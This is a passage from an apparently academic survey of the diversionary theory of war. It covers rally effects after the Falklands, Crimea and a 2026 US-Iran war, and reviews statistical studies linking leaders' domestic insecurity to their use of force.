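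Margaret Thatcher's recovery in the polls in 1982 is the standard British example. In December 1981, Gallup found that only 25 per cent of the public approved of her as prime minister. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands the following April, and British forces retook them in June. By then, around half the public approved of her. Her party won a large majority in the election of June 1983.

Sanders, Ward, Marsh and Fletcher (1987), in *Government Popularity and the Falklands War*, argued that the economy explained most of the rise in Conservative support. The party had begun to recover before the invasion, as people grew more optimistic about their own finances. After accounting for this in their statistical model, they estimated that the war added at most three percentage points, for only three months.

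Clarke, Mishler and Whiteley (1990) reanalysed the same period in *Recapturing the Falklands* and concluded that the war had mattered more than this, though the economy had mattered too. The two causes are hard to separate because the government presented a budget only weeks before the invasion. The war may also have made people more optimistic about the economy, as the Gulf War did in the United States. If so, a model that attributes all the optimism to economic policy will understate the war's effect.

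Thatcher was responding to an invasion, and she won the war. Whatever the size of the rally, her experience shows at most that a leader can benefit from successfully defending national territory. The Conservatives also won a smaller share of the vote in 1983 than in 1979, so the 1983 result owed something to a divided opposition.

### Putin after Crimea

Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 seems to be a clearer case of a leader gaining from an aggressive act. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, recorded Vladimir Putin's approval at 65 per cent in January 2014, 69 per cent in February and 80 per cent in March. It remained above 80 per cent for about four years, far longer than a typical American rally, until the government announced an unpopular rise in the pension age in 2018. The annexation was quick and almost bloodless, and state television faced little competition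 in presenting it.

In autocracies, including China, people may tell an interviewer that they approve of the leader because they fear the consequences of saying otherwise. A list experiment can reduce this problem because nobody has to reveal their opinion of the leader. Half the respondents see a list of three other politicians and report only how many they support. The other half see the same list with the leader added. If the first group supports 1.2 people on average and the second group 2.0, the difference of 0.8 implies that 80 per cent support the leader.

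Frye, Gehlbach, Marquardt and Reuter ran such experiments in early 2015 (*Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, 2017). They estimated Putin's support at about 80 per cent, within ten points of the share who said they supported him when asked directly, and concluded that most of his popularity was genuine.

Hale (2022) was more sceptical about the rally itself in *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade?* He combined a list experiment with a panel survey that interviewed the same people before and after the annexation of Crimea. He found that about three quarters of those who switched to supporting Putin were at least partly insincere, apparently because they thought support had become the socially acceptable answer. The two findings are compatible, since most of Putin's supporters in 2015 had already approved of him before the annexation.

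Insincere support can still protect an autocrat. A general considering a coup, or a citizen thinking of joining a protest, has to guess how many others would take part. If nearly everyone claims to support the leader, either may decide they would be acting alone.

### The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel launched a full-scale air attack on Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In the *New York Times* polling average, which Ramsay and Gallagher use, President Donald Trump's approval had already fallen from 50 per cent at his inauguration in January 2025 to 41 per cent just before the war. By 7 April, when the two sides announced a two-week ceasefire, it was 39 per cent.

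A rally could have slowed the decline without reversing it. Trump had lost about nine points in 13 months, and at that rate he would have lost a little under one point in those five and a half weeks. He actually lost two, so there is no sign that a rally slowed the decline, though the difference is too small to prove that the war hurt him at that stage.

Limited American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 may have helped Donald Trump's support slightly more. His average approval rating levelled off at around 44 per cent for a few months after the strikes, then began to fall again, although this does not prove that the strikes were the reason.

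Support for the war itself did rise at first. According to Brookings' *Most Americans say the Iran war is bad for America* (2026), a University of Maryland poll in early February found 21 per cent in favour of attacking Iran and nearly a third undecided. In the first days of the war, between 41 and 50 per cent approved of the military action. Much of the increase came from Republicans, whose support rose from 40 per cent before the war to 77 per cent in an early wartime poll. Some of the increase may reflect the difference between supporting a proposed attack and approving of a war that has begun.

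The early support did not last. The war paused several times without ending. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. It pledged to reopen the strait to commercial ships, but went back on that pledge after Trump imposed a naval blockade on 13 April. *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reported a preliminary agreement in mid-June that left Iran's nuclear programme to later talks. Fighting soon resumed, and intensified in July. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) described another truce in August, again without a lasting settlement.

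The diplomacy did little to raise Trump's support. Scripps News' *Trump’s approval on Iran stays low despite new deal* (2026) reported that 65 per cent disapproved of his handling of Iran in June. The next survey in the same series, reported in Sanders and Catalini's *How views on Trump's handling of Iran have shifted* (2026), found that by late July only 28 per cent approved and about two thirds thought the war had not been worthwhile. Approval among Republicans had fallen from 71 to 61 per cent.

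In September, Lange's *Poll* (2026) reported Trump's overall approval at 32 per cent, then a record low. It fell to 31 per cent in October. A Reuters/Ipsos poll put it at 32 per cent again in mid-November, after his party had lost both houses of Congress (Dunya News, *Iran war, rising fuel costs weigh on Trump*, 2026). The table shows support for the war or the strikes in these and other polls.

| Interviews or publication, 2026 | Pollster | Support |
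|---|---|---|
| 5–9 February, before the war | University of Maryland | 21% |
| 28 February–1 March | CNN | 41% |
| 28 February–2 March | Fox News | 50% |
| 2–4 March | Marist | 44% |
| 6–8 March | Quinnipiac | 40% |
| 13–15 March | Ipsos | 38% |
| 27–29 March | Reuters/Ipsos | 35% |
| 29 July (published) | Quinnipiac | 30% |
| 21 September (published) | Reuters/Ipsos | 34% |
| 13–16 November | Reuters/Ipsos | 31% |

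Differences between pollsters partly reflect the wording of their questions. For example, Ramsay and Gallagher found less support for "war" than for "military action". Quinnipiac's own figures fell ten points between March and July.

### Explanations for the missing rally

Polarization is one explanation. Hurley (2026), in *Does U.S. public opinion support President Trump on the war in Iran?*, argues that a rally needs supportive messages from politicians of both parties, which are hard to get in such a divided country. Cassier, in *The myth of rally round the flag*, reports that about three months into the war, 90 per cent of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of it, while 73 per cent of Republicans were supportive. Only 23 per cent of independents approved.

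A large rally in a president's approval has to come from independents and opponents, because too few members of the president's own party are left to win over. Suppose that party makes up 30 per cent of the public and 85 per cent of its members already approve of the president. Even if a war won over all the other members, overall approval would rise by only 4.5 points.

The administration also made little effort to win them over in advance. Hurley contrasts this with 1991, when the elder Bush spent months building a coalition and pursuing diplomacy, and with the six-month campaign to justify invading Iraq in 2003. In 2026 the administration presented five aims at the outset, from preventing a nuclear-armed Iran to encouraging Iranians to overthrow their government. These implied different kinds of war with different end points. A Quinnipiac poll in the second week of the war found that 62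 per cent thought the administration had not clearly explained its reasons, and 59 per cent did not believe that Iran had posed an imminent military threat.

Fuel prices, which news reports most often blamed, cannot easily explain why there was no rally at the start, but they better explain the later decline in support. About 60 per cent already disapproved of the military action in the CNN poll that ended on 1 March, before the economic effects could have reached most households. Fuel prices rose after Iran closed the strait. By July, petrol cost more than $4 a gallon on average, and about four in ten Americans called its cost a major source of stress, up from three in ten in February.

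The war also brought no quick victory like that of 1991, and most Americans had never expected one. By 8 March, 71 per cent thought the war would last for months or longer. Support for the war did not rise after Khamenei's death, an early success that might have changed minds, and only 48 per cent considered the killings of Iranian leaders justified. By the end of April, 61 per cent thought the operation had done more harm than good. In May, fewer than one in six believed that the United States was winning.

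The polls cannot show how much each factor contributed, because all were present at once. Ramsay and Gallagher add that tariffs and the use of lethal force against protesters were damaging Trump's overall rating. But the opposition came early, which suggests that polarization and the lack of preparation explain the missing rally, and that fuel prices and the long stalemate did more damage later.

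### What the president may have expected

The absence of a rally does not show why Trump went to war, and a large rally would not have shown it either. His motive depends on what he wanted and expected beforehand, and polls taken afterwards measure only how the public reacted. He may have hoped for a rally and been wrong, or he may have cared mainly about Iran's weapons and accepted that the war would hurt him politically.

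The February poll is slightly more useful evidence, since it was available before the decision. Only 21 per cent of the public favoured attacking, so an adviser who cared only about the president's popularity had good reason to argue against it. But nearly a third were undecided, and an optimistic adviser could have hoped to persuade them.

A leader can easily overestimate the chance of a rally, because the rallies people remember are the largest ones. Morris notes that many journalists treat the effect as reliable. Political scientists made the same mistake in the 1960s, when Kenneth Waltz wrote that a crisis raised the president's standing whether or not the response was effective. They corrected it only after counting the forgotten crises too.

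Even the corrected record might have misled a president in 2026. The small averages come mostly from minor disputes, and Baker and Oneal had found that full-scale wars consistently produced large rallies. A president who also expected to win quickly could reasonably have taken the 1991 Gulf War as a guide. Ramsay and Gallagher report that the administration had dismissed the possibility that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, because Iran had never done so.

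## Statistics on American presidents and the use of force

Presidents might use force in the hope of a rally even though most rallies are small. To test this, political scientists have compared how often presidents used force when they were in trouble at home and when they were not. The United States suits this method because it has fixed elections, frequent approval polls, detailed economic figures and many military operations.

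Much of the research uses a list of American military deployments that Blechman and Kaplan published in 1978 and later scholars extended to cover 1870 to 1995. A typical entry might be a president sending an aircraft carrier towards the coast of a threatened ally. Murray points out that the original list covered deployments in which American forces did not fight. Researchers who relied on it therefore tested whether presidents in trouble make more shows of force, not whether they start more wars.

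### Evidence for diversion

*The President and the Political Use of Force* (Ostrom and Job, 1986) began the modern debate. Ostrom and Job assumed that a president cannot weigh every fact and so follows a fairly simple rule based on a few lasting concerns. Some are international, such as tension with the Soviet Union, and others are domestic, such as the economy and approval ratings. They estimated the probability that the president would make a major use of force in each quarter from 1949 to 1976, and found that domestic conditions predicted it better than international ones.

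This was awkward for realists, who explain foreign policy by the threats a state faces and treat it as separate from domestic politics. They could reply that Ostrom and Job had measured those threats badly, since general tension between the superpowers is a poor measure of the danger in a particular month. James and Oneal (1991), in *The Influence of Domestic and International Politics*, therefore added a measure of the severity of international crises under way at the time. They still found a domestic influence, and Murray lists their article among those that link the use of force to both approval and a troubled economy.

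Morgan and Bickers (1992), in *Domestic Discontent and the External Use of Force*, argued that presidents have more reason to act when they lose support within their own party, because they need its backing to win renomination and pass laws. If two presidents both have 45 per cent approval, the one losing party members has more reason to act than the one unpopular only with people who would never have voted for that president. Morgan and Bickers expected the response to stop short of war. They compared American uses of force from 1953 to 1976 with presidents' approval among members of their own party, and found strong support for their version of the theory using several statistical techniques.

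Fordham (1998), in *Partisanship, Macroeconomic Policy, and U.S. Uses of Force*, reasoned that a president who can fix an economic problem has less need to divert attention from it. Republicans are more reluctant than Democrats to fight unemployment with policies that might cause inflation, while Democrats are more reluctant to fight inflation with policies that might cost jobs. Fordham found that between 1949 and 1994 Republican presidents were more likely to use force when unemployment was high, and Democratic presidents when inflation was high. Averaging the two parties together could easily hide both patterns.

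In 1995 the economists Hess and Orphanides reported that the United States had started or escalated a conflict in more than 60 per cent of the years when the economy was weak and the president could run again, compared with about 30 per cent of other years. This fits the threshold rule, under which a president who cannot be re-elected gains nothing from a rally. But few years meet both conditions, so a handful of decisions could account for much of the difference.

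### Evidence against it

Meernik and Waterman (1996), in *The Myth of the Diversionary Use of Force by American Presidents*, objected that these studies compared periods of time when they should have compared crises. Presidents decide whether to use force when something happens abroad, not every quarter. When Meernik and Waterman compared crises, they found little connection between a president's domestic troubles and the use of force.

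Gowa (1998), in *Politics at the Water's Edge*, reached a similar result in a different way. In her model, two parties with different preferences take turns in office. If they met only once, each would follow its own policy. Because they expect to alternate for many years, they can settle on a common policy instead. The election calendar does not affect the use of force in either case. Her data, which began in 1870, showed no difference between parties and no election cycle.

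A period that long supplies more cases, but using it means assuming that presidents in the 1880s, who had no approval polls, responded to the same pressures as Ronald Reagan. Fordham's *Another Look at "Parties, Voters, and the Use of Force Abroad"* (2002) re-examined Gowa's findings with a more suitable list of incidents and allowed for the possibility that the relationship had changed since 1870. Pickering and Kisangani's *The Dividends of Diversion* (2009) counts his article as evidence for diversion.

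In all, they list eight statistical studies that support diversion by American presidents and five that challenge it. This count is weak evidence for either side because several of the studies reanalyse the same incidents. Results have also changed with the method, even for a single researcher. According to Murray, DeRouen linked the use of force to approval but not to the economy in 1995, and to the economy but not to approval in 2000.

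### Which incidents to count

Mitchell and Moore (2002), in *Presidential Uses of Force During the Cold War*, found three problems with Ostrom and Job's analysis. The first was that Ostrom and Job recorded only whether the president had used force in a quarter, so a quarter with four operations counted the same as a quarter with one.

They had also left out minor uses of force. If a president in trouble tends to order small, safe operations, as Morgan and Bickers expected, a study of major operations will miss most of the diversion. But including many routine naval visits can hide a real change in the few operations that a president personally considers.

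The third problem was that one use of force often leads to another, especially against a lasting rival. When a president sends warships to the same coast in four successive quarters because of one continuing quarrel, a model that treats these as four separate decisions will exaggerate how much evidence there is. If unemployment happened to be high that year, it will seem to have caused all four.

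After correcting for these problems, Mitchell and Moore found that international conditions had a larger effect than approval or the economy. This reversed Ostrom and Job's ranking for the same Cold War presidents, though domestic conditions may still have had some effect.

### Opportunities to use force

Meernik and Waterman's objection is harder to answer than it looks. Meernik (1991), in *Presidential Decision Making and the Political Use of Military Force*, compiled 412 crises in which a president could plausibly have considered using force. Researchers can use this list to measure how often presidents used force when they had an opportunity. But the number of opportunities may itself depend on the president's troubles.

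The table below covers two invented records of 80 quarters each. In both, the president is in trouble at home half the time.

| | Quarters | Crises | Uses of force | Uses per quarter | Uses per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A, in trouble | 40 | 20 | 10 | 25% | 50% |
| Record A, secure | 40 | 10 | 5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Record B, in trouble | 40 | 8 | 6 | 15% | 75% |
| Record B, secure | 40 | 12 | 6 | 15% | 50% |

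In record A, a president in trouble uses force twice as often per quarter, but no more often per crisis. If the ten extra crises arose abroad by coincidence, there was no diversion, and the count per quarter shows a false effect. But if the president provoked them, the diversion was real and the count per crisis misses it.

Rivals' behaviour alone could produce Record B, which looks like diversion that only the count by crises can detect. Suppose that presidents always use force in serious crises and never in minor ones, and that rivals avoid minor quarrels with a president in trouble. Each half of the record then contains six serious crises and six uses of force, but the secure president also faces six minor crises and the troubled one only two. The secure president therefore uses force in six of twelve crises and the troubled one in six of eight, although both respond to each kind of crisis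 in the same way.

To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to explain both why crises happen and how presidents respond. Meernik (2000) modelled both in *Modeling International Crises and the Political Use of Military Force*. He warned that many earlier findings of diversion might have arisen only because more crises occurred at certain times. Pickering and Kisangani count his article among those that challenge the theory.

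Finding a neutral list of crises is also difficult. The political scientists Howell and Pevehouse compiled theirs from the *New York Times*. Foster and Warren (2016), in *Testing electoral theories of US military deployment*, point out that foreign crises compete with recessions and scandals for space in a newspaper. A minor incident abroad may go unreported during a bad recession. The list would then omit opportunities to use force from periods when the president was in trouble, which would make him look quicker to use it than he was.

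### Approval as cause and effect

Approval ratings are also hard to interpret because they may be a result of using force as well as a reason for it. If a strike early in a quarter raises the president's rating, the quarter's average will also rise, which can hide the fact that the president acted because the rating was low. A long war can lead to the opposite error, because it lowers approval and also leads to further operations, which can look diversionary when they are not.

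Low approval and foreign conflict may also share a cause. Foster and Warren give the example of an incompetent president who manages the economy badly and fails to calm disputes abroad. Low approval and foreign conflict would then occur together even if the president never meant to use the conflict as a distraction.

To get around this, they looked for economic trouble that could not have been caused by a conflict. They used a series of changes in American interest rates from which two economists had removed everything the central bank's own forecasts could explain, so what remains should be close to accidental. If presidents use force as a diversion, an accidental squeeze on the economy should lower their approval and then lead to more uses of force. Foster and Warren found no significant effect on the use of force. Presidents also issued somewhat fewer executive orders on foreign policy,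 which suggests they turned towards the problem at home, though that result was statistically weak.

They warn that their data may be too thin to detect a real effect, and their results support the warning. Approval did not fall significantly until 39 months after an interest-rate shock, which is most of a four-year term. If the shocks barely affected presidents' popularity before then, studying them could show little about what unpopular presidents do.

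In his doctoral thesis *Diversionary temptations*, Burbach (2003) found that presidents used force slightly more often in recessions, but less often when their approval was low for reasons other than the economy. Colaresi's point about public suspicion of a president's motives may explain the second finding. Burbach concluded that the diversionary incentive was generally weak because force brought modest gains and presidents had other ways to seek support.

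### The effect of Congress

A president's weakness in Congress may affect the use of force more than weakness in the polls does. In *Presidents, Congress and the Use of Force* (2005), Howell and Pevehouse counted uses of force in each quarter from 1945 to 2000. Major uses of force were more frequent when the president's party was strong in Congress, but the party balance had no such effect on minor ones. They found a link with the economy, but none with approval or the election calendar.

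An opposition majority in Congress can hold hearings and threaten to withhold money. Its members can also criticise an operation on television, which may turn voters against it. A president who expects this has less to gain from a large deployment. A small one may be over before Congress reacts. On this account, a president who has lost control of Congress is less likely to start a large operation, which is the opposite of what diversionary theory predicts for a politically weak leader.

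Brulé reached a different conclusion in 2006, finding that a weak economy made American presidents more likely to start disputes when Congress opposed them. Presidents need a friendly Congress to pass economic laws in response to a recession. Without one, they may turn to foreign policy because it is the one field in which they can still act alone. Both findings could be true if opposition in Congress discourages large operations in general but makes small disputes more tempting in a recession.

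Congress may not be the cause at all, since voters may give one party the presidency and both houses of Congress in the same years in which they would support a bolder foreign policy. Foster and Warren tried to rule this out by looking at elections from 1870 to 1994 that only just produced such unified government, or only just failed to. The outcome of elections that close should be almost a matter of luck.

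They found no significant difference in the use of force, but their estimates are too imprecise to reject Howell and Pevehouse's argument. The three estimates imply about 25 to 75 per cent more uses of force under barely unified government, and chance could easily have produced any of them. The comparison was also not perfectly random, because there were more narrow wins for unified government than chance would explain, and they tended to come later in the period. Foster and Warren's list also does not separate major uses of force from minor ones, and Howell and Pevehouse found that the effect of Congress differed between the two.

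### Drone strikes before elections

The strongest recent evidence for diversion comes from drone strikes, an option that earlier presidents did not have. These strikes put no American pilot at risk, and polls have found that more Americans support them than oppose them. *Strategic Drones* (Alfano, Clarr and colleagues, 2025) covers 989 strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen between 2009 and 2020. Under Barack Obama, the weekly chance of at least one strike was about 35 percentage points higher in the five weeks up to a presidential or midterm election. The rate returned to normal after the election but did not fall below it, so the military was not simply carrying out later strikes early.

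The exact size of the effect is doubtful. Strikes took place in 76 per cent of weeks under Obama, so the chance cannot have risen by 35 points from that level. The estimate comes from a linear model, which can predict chances above 100 per cent, and the margin of error puts it between about 9 and 61 points. It is also based on only four elections, or about 20 weeks. Obama was a candidate in only one, so any electoral motive in the other three must have been to help his party.

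Alfano and colleagues used cloud cover to test whether politics was the reason, because thick cloud prevents strikes and is unrelated to American elections. For most of the year, cloud over three of the countries made no difference to strikes in the fourth. In the weeks before an election, a marked increase in cloud over the other three raised the chance of a strike in the fourth by 18.5 percentage points. This suggests that officials wanted strikes somewhere and cared less about where.

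A leaked military document showed that a president's approval for a strike expired after 60 days, which allowed a further test. If Obama approved unusually many strikes before an election and cloud then delayed them, they should have taken place soon after the vote, before the approvals expired, and they did. Neither airstrikes by piloted aircraft, which were less popular, nor drone strikes that the United States never confirmed became more common before elections.

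The evidence that Obama advertised the strikes is weaker. Before elections, his speeches were more likely to mention drone strikes if one had taken place the week before. But the same estimates imply that he mentioned them about as often as at other times of year. The difference arose because he talked about them less after weeks without a strike.

Strikes were also more likely in weeks when cable news was more negative about the president, whether or not an election was near. The pattern disappeared when a disaster in the United States was already filling the news. We would expect these results if presidents used strikes to change the subject, although a bad week in a foreign war could produce both negative coverage and more strikes.

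Alfano and colleagues found no increase in drone strikes before elections in Donald Trump's first term. Trump had handed much of the authority over the strikes to the military, and he instead posted about 30 per cent more on Twitter before elections. Two presidents with the same incentive seem to have used different tools, which may be one reason averages across presidents have been so inconsistent.

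Chávez and Gannon (2023) found that in American military operations from 1989 to 2021, the United States relied more on high-technology means of force in conflicts it was already fighting when more people disapproved of the president. They explain this as the result of bargaining between civilian leaders and the armed forces. A large ground force brings more casualties and leaves commanders in charge of the details. A president can order a specific cruise missile strike but cannot direct how soldiers enter a city, so presidents worried about voters prefer missiles. This is close to the opposite of gambling for resurrection, since political trouble makes the president more careful about risk.

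### Why wars are harder to study

Small operations are frequent enough to analyse statistically, and the evidence suggests that domestic politics sometimes affects their timing and form. Murray thinks calling diversion a myth would go too far, and suggests it may just be rare. The drone strikes fit this view because they took place within campaigns that had begun for other reasons. An approaching election may have changed the week of an attack without changing whom the United States was fighting.

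Full-scale wars are too rare to study with the same methods. If secure presidents started one in 4 per cent of years and presidents in trouble did so in 8 per cent, 40 years of each would produce an average of 1.6 and 3.2 wars. Trouble at home would have doubled the risk, but the difference in the number of wars would be too small to distinguish from chance. Trump had authorised force in seven countries in his second term by early March 2026, according to Chatham House's *Trump, the polls, and the war with Iran* (2026), but the Iran war adds only one case to the count of large wars.

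The United States has never fought a full-scale war against a nuclear-armed state, so the data contain no such cases, and researchers cannot safely extend the results for smaller operations to one. A drone strike appeals to a president in trouble because its targets can do little in return, whereas a nuclear power could destroy American cities. Meernik's model of presidential decisions treated avoiding war with the Soviet Union as one of the president's basic goals, alongside preserving credibility at home and abroad. If that is right, the prospect of nuclear retaliation would restrain a president in ways that data on naval deployments and drone strikes cannot measure.

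## Cross-national statistics on leaders and disputes

American presidents have little reason to fear a coup, so their record cannot show how a leader who does fear one would act. To compare the two kinds of insecurity, researchers need data from many countries, including some without opinion polls. They therefore have to infer a leader's insecurity from other signs, such as riots and strikes reported in newspapers, slow growth, high inflation, an approaching election, or how long the leader has held power.

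Researchers also have to choose what to compare. In the simplest studies, they test whether a country started more militarized disputes in years when it had trouble at home. In others, they look at pairs of states and test whether one started a dispute with the other, counting Chile acting against Argentina separately from Argentina acting against Chile. Studying pairs lets them account for a shared border, the military balance or an old quarrel.

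### Unrest and foreign conflict

In 1963 the political scientist Rudolph Rummel compared 77 countries from 1955 to 1957. He counted nine kinds of domestic conflict, such as riots and purges, and thirteen kinds of foreign conflict, such as troop movements and expulsions of ambassadors, and found almost no connection between the two. Raymond Tanter repeated the study for 83 countries from 1958 to 1960 and also found little connection, apart from a weak link between unrest and foreign conflict in later years.

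Levy criticised these studies, among others. A count of a country's foreign conflicts does not show who started them, and the overall correlation could be close to zero because unrest makes some governments more aggressive and others more cautious.

Researchers therefore began to sort countries by type of government. By 2003, when Chiozza and Goemans reviewed this work in *Peace through Insecurity*, scholars had named democracies, autocracies, oligarchies, unstable regimes and regimes in transition as especially prone to diversion. None of these claims had general statistical support.

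In 1997, Christopher Gelpi gave one of the clearer reasons to expect democracies and autocracies to differ. A government facing protests can give the protesters what they want, repress them, or divert attention abroad. Autocrats can repress more easily than elected leaders can, so elected leaders have more reason to choose diversion. Gelpi examined 180 international crises between 1948 and 1982 and found that protest at home made democratic challengers more likely to use force, but not authoritarian ones. All of his cases were crises already under way, so the result is about escalation and does not show that democracies with unrest start more crises.

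Feeney (2012), in *Deciding to Divert*, added resignation to the list of alternatives and divided autocracies into military, single-party and personalist regimes (those dominated by one person). The effect of unrest on whether states started disputes between 1946 and 2000 varied with regime type, but not as Feeney had predicted. Feeney found limited support for predictions that also took account of rivalry between the two states.

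Feeney suspected that the measure of unrest was partly to blame. A march of 10,000 people is routine in Paris, but in a police state it may be the start of a revolution. A better test would measure the leader's risk of losing office.

### Insecure leaders start fewer crises

Chiozza and Goemans tried this with data on 1,505 leaders of 162 countries from 1919 to 1992. They recorded each leader separately for each year in office. In 1953, for example, the United States has one entry for Harry Truman and another for Dwight Eisenhower, because Eisenhower, not Truman, decided to start a crisis with Guatemala. They measured whether each leader started an international crisis by threatening or using force. The average chance of this was about 1 per cent a year.

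A leader's insecurity and a crisis may each cause the other. To separate the two effects, Chiozza and Goemans used facts about leaders and their countries to predict each leader's risk of losing office and of starting a crisis. They then tested whether each predicted risk helped explain the other outcome. This works only if some of the facts affect a leader's security without affecting the decision to start a crisis in any other way. For these, they chose the leader's age, the typical length of rule in the country, and the results of recent conflicts.

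The table shows the estimated chance that a leader would start a crisis in a given year. A regime is in turmoil when its political system has broken down or is changing.

| Type of regime | Low risk of losing office | Median risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mixed | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Democracy | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| In turmoil | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

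Secure leaders were about three times as likely to start a crisis as insecure ones, the opposite of what diversionary theory predicts. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson had argued in 1995 that a leader with plenty of support can survive a defeat, which would explain this result. The threshold rule gives the same result if defeat does a secure leader little harm. Suppose such a leader has an 85 per cent chance of keeping office without fighting, 95 per cent after a victory and 80 per cent after a defeat. The leader then gains from fighting if the chance of victory is above one in three.

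Elected leaders started crises about half as often as autocrats, but this difference disappeared once Chiozza and Goemans accounted for elected leaders' greater risk of losing office. This suggests that elections make leaders less likely to start crises because they make them less secure in office.

Economic growth affected the likelihood of crises in two opposite ways that roughly cancelled out. It made leaders more secure, which made them more willing to start crises, but among equally secure leaders it made crises less likely. A study that only compared recessions with crises could therefore find no link even though the economy mattered.

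The statistics did support part of the case for gambling. A democratic leader at peace had about a 17 per cent chance of losing office in a year, compared with 9 per cent after a victory and 15 per cent after a defeat. If winning helps so much and losing does so little harm, insecure leaders should be eager to fight. One possible reason they are not is that defeat would be more dangerous for some of them than these figures suggest. The figures cover only conflicts that leaders chose to enter or could not avoid, and leaders whom a defeat would have ruined may have stayed out.

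Another possibility is that the approach of a crisis may itself make leaders more likely to lose office. Other things being equal, democratic leaders at peace had about a 9 per cent chance of losing office when the risk of their starting a crisis was low and 34 per cent when it was high, the opposite of what a rally effect would produce.

One weakness of the method is that age may directly affect a leader's willingness to start a conflict, as well as affecting it through the risk of losing office. Another is that the result of one conflict may affect the decision to start another. When Chiozza and Goemans allowed for the second weakness, the estimated effect of insecurity halved but remained statistically significant.

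Their measure also depends heavily on things that change slowly, such as the type of regime and how long its leaders usually last. It can distinguish an Italian prime minister of the 1970s from a Soviet general secretary, but it is less suited to detecting a sudden weakening of one leader's position, which is mostly what diversionary theory is about.

### Election defeats and coups

The 2003 study treated an election defeat and a coup as the same event. In their 2011 book, Chiozza and Goemans separated them, using more than 80 years of data. They found that a higher risk of forcible removal made leaders more likely to start conflicts, while a higher risk of regular removal did not.

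The two findings are compatible. Suppose that secure leaders have a 1.6 per cent chance of starting a crisis each year. Suppose also that of 100 insecure leaders, 80 expect to lose an election and have a 0.8 per cent chance, while 20 fear a coup and have a 2.4 per cent chance. The insecure leaders average 1.12 per cent, so insecurity appears to reduce the chance of a crisis even though fear of a coup raises it by half.

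The earlier study contained a hint of this, since leaders of regimes in turmoil were about twice as likely as autocrats to start a crisis at the same overall risk of losing office. Coups and revolts probably make up more of that risk for these leaders, although a collapsing state has other reasons to come into conflict with its neighbours.

The same difficulty applies to the later finding. Countries where coups are common often have large armies, weak courts and disputed borders, any of which could lead to conflict even if the leader has no private motive. Chiozza and Goemans also studied Central American leaders from 1848 to 1918. Comparing neighbouring countries with similar institutions removes some of these differences, but a small region of weak states is a poor guide to how the leader of a great power would act.

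### Time in office

Time in office is another measure of a leader's security. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, start from the idea that a new autocrat does not yet know which supporters to trust. Over time the autocrat replaces those who seem unreliable. Those who remain can expect to keep receiving favours, which gives them more reason to stay loyal and makes the autocrat harder to remove. Elected leaders depend on too many people to reward each one privately, so they gain much less security from long service.

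Saddam Hussein had been in power for over ten years when he invaded Kuwait, and he survived a crushing defeat. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, had held office for about 18 months when he tried to regain control of the Suez Canal in 1956, and he resigned after the attempt failed. The theory therefore predicts that autocrats will start more disputes the longer they rule, while elected leaders will start them at a fairly steady rate.

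Valenzuela Correa and Smith studied how leaders' time in power relates to conflict, using monthly data on 178 countries from 1840 to 2014. Their estimates imply that an autocrat with ten years in power was about 40 per cent more likely to start a dispute in a given month than one who had just taken over, and about two thirds more likely to start a violent one. An elected leader was about a quarter less likely to start a dispute after ten years, and about two fifths less likely to start a violent one.

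The finding about autocrats is firmer than the one about elected leaders. It held when Valenzuela Correa and Smith controlled for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected every country in the same year. With those controls, the decline in disputes started by elected leaders was no longer distinguishable from chance.

The fitted curve for autocrats is an inverted U that peaks after about 11 years. Bak (2020) divides an autocrat's rule into an early power struggle, a period of consolidation and a final decline, and argues that conflict is most likely in the middle period. That work led Valenzuela Correa and Smith to allow for such a curve. Few autocrats last much longer than a decade, so the downward part of the curve is less certain.

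An autocrat in the middle period has usually defeated the early challengers and is fairly secure, so this pattern suggests that autocrats fight when they are secure enough to risk it. Although the pattern resembles Arno Mayer's view that leaders in moderate trouble are the most dangerous, it provides little evidence that moderate insecurity makes autocrats fight.

To test Mayer's view, researchers would need to compare leaders at low, moderate and high risk of removal, and allow for the possibility that those at moderate risk are the most dangerous. In 2003, Chiozza and Goemans assumed that the effect of risk ran in the same direction throughout, so their method would have missed this pattern.

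Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model also implies that leaders who are very likely to lose office will gamble for resurrection. They did not test this prediction. Testing it would require a reliable measure of each leader's chances of staying in office.

A test using data on 105 democracies from 1945 to 2014 found that leaders were no more likely to start a dispute in the six months before an election than at other times. This average could hide opposite effects, since a leader who is behind may gamble while one who is ahead avoids risk. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility three weeks before the election of June 1981, and his party finished first by only about 10,000 votes. But this is a single case, and Begin also had a strategic reason to attack.

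### New leaders and their rivals

New leaders can be involved in conflicts for reasons unrelated to distracting the public. A foreign rival does not know how determined a new leader is, and may make threats to find out. The leader has a reason to respond aggressively, because a reputation for weakness will invite more demands. These threats and responses can make war more likely even though neither side wants it. Cathy Wu, Amanda Licht and Scott Wolford call this the turnover trap in *Same as the Old Boss* (2021).

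They expected the trap to arise only when the rival is uncertain about the new leader and expects to deal with that leader for a long time. In a democracy, these conditions hold when the new leader comes from outside the previous governing coalition, since a leader from the same coalition will probably continue its policies. In an autocracy, they hold when an heir takes over the old ruler's supporters. A leader who seizes power violently may not last long enough to be worth testing.

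Wu, Licht and Wolford studied disputes between rival states from 1918 to 2007. They found that disputes were most likely to escalate early in a leader's tenure, and less likely as it went on, for two kinds of leader: democratic leaders who had replaced someone from a rival party, and autocrats who came from their predecessor's camp. They found no such decline for other leaders. Binghamton University's *Turnover test* gives the example of Donald Trump, who had just replaced a president of the other party, and Kim Jong Un, who had inherited power from his father. The two exchanged threats in 2017.

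This may be compatible with the finding that new autocrats start fewer disputes. Wu, Licht and Wolford measured whether disputes between rivals escalated, while Valenzuela Correa and Smith counted how many disputes leaders started with any country. A new autocrat might start few disputes and still respond fiercely when a rival starts one.

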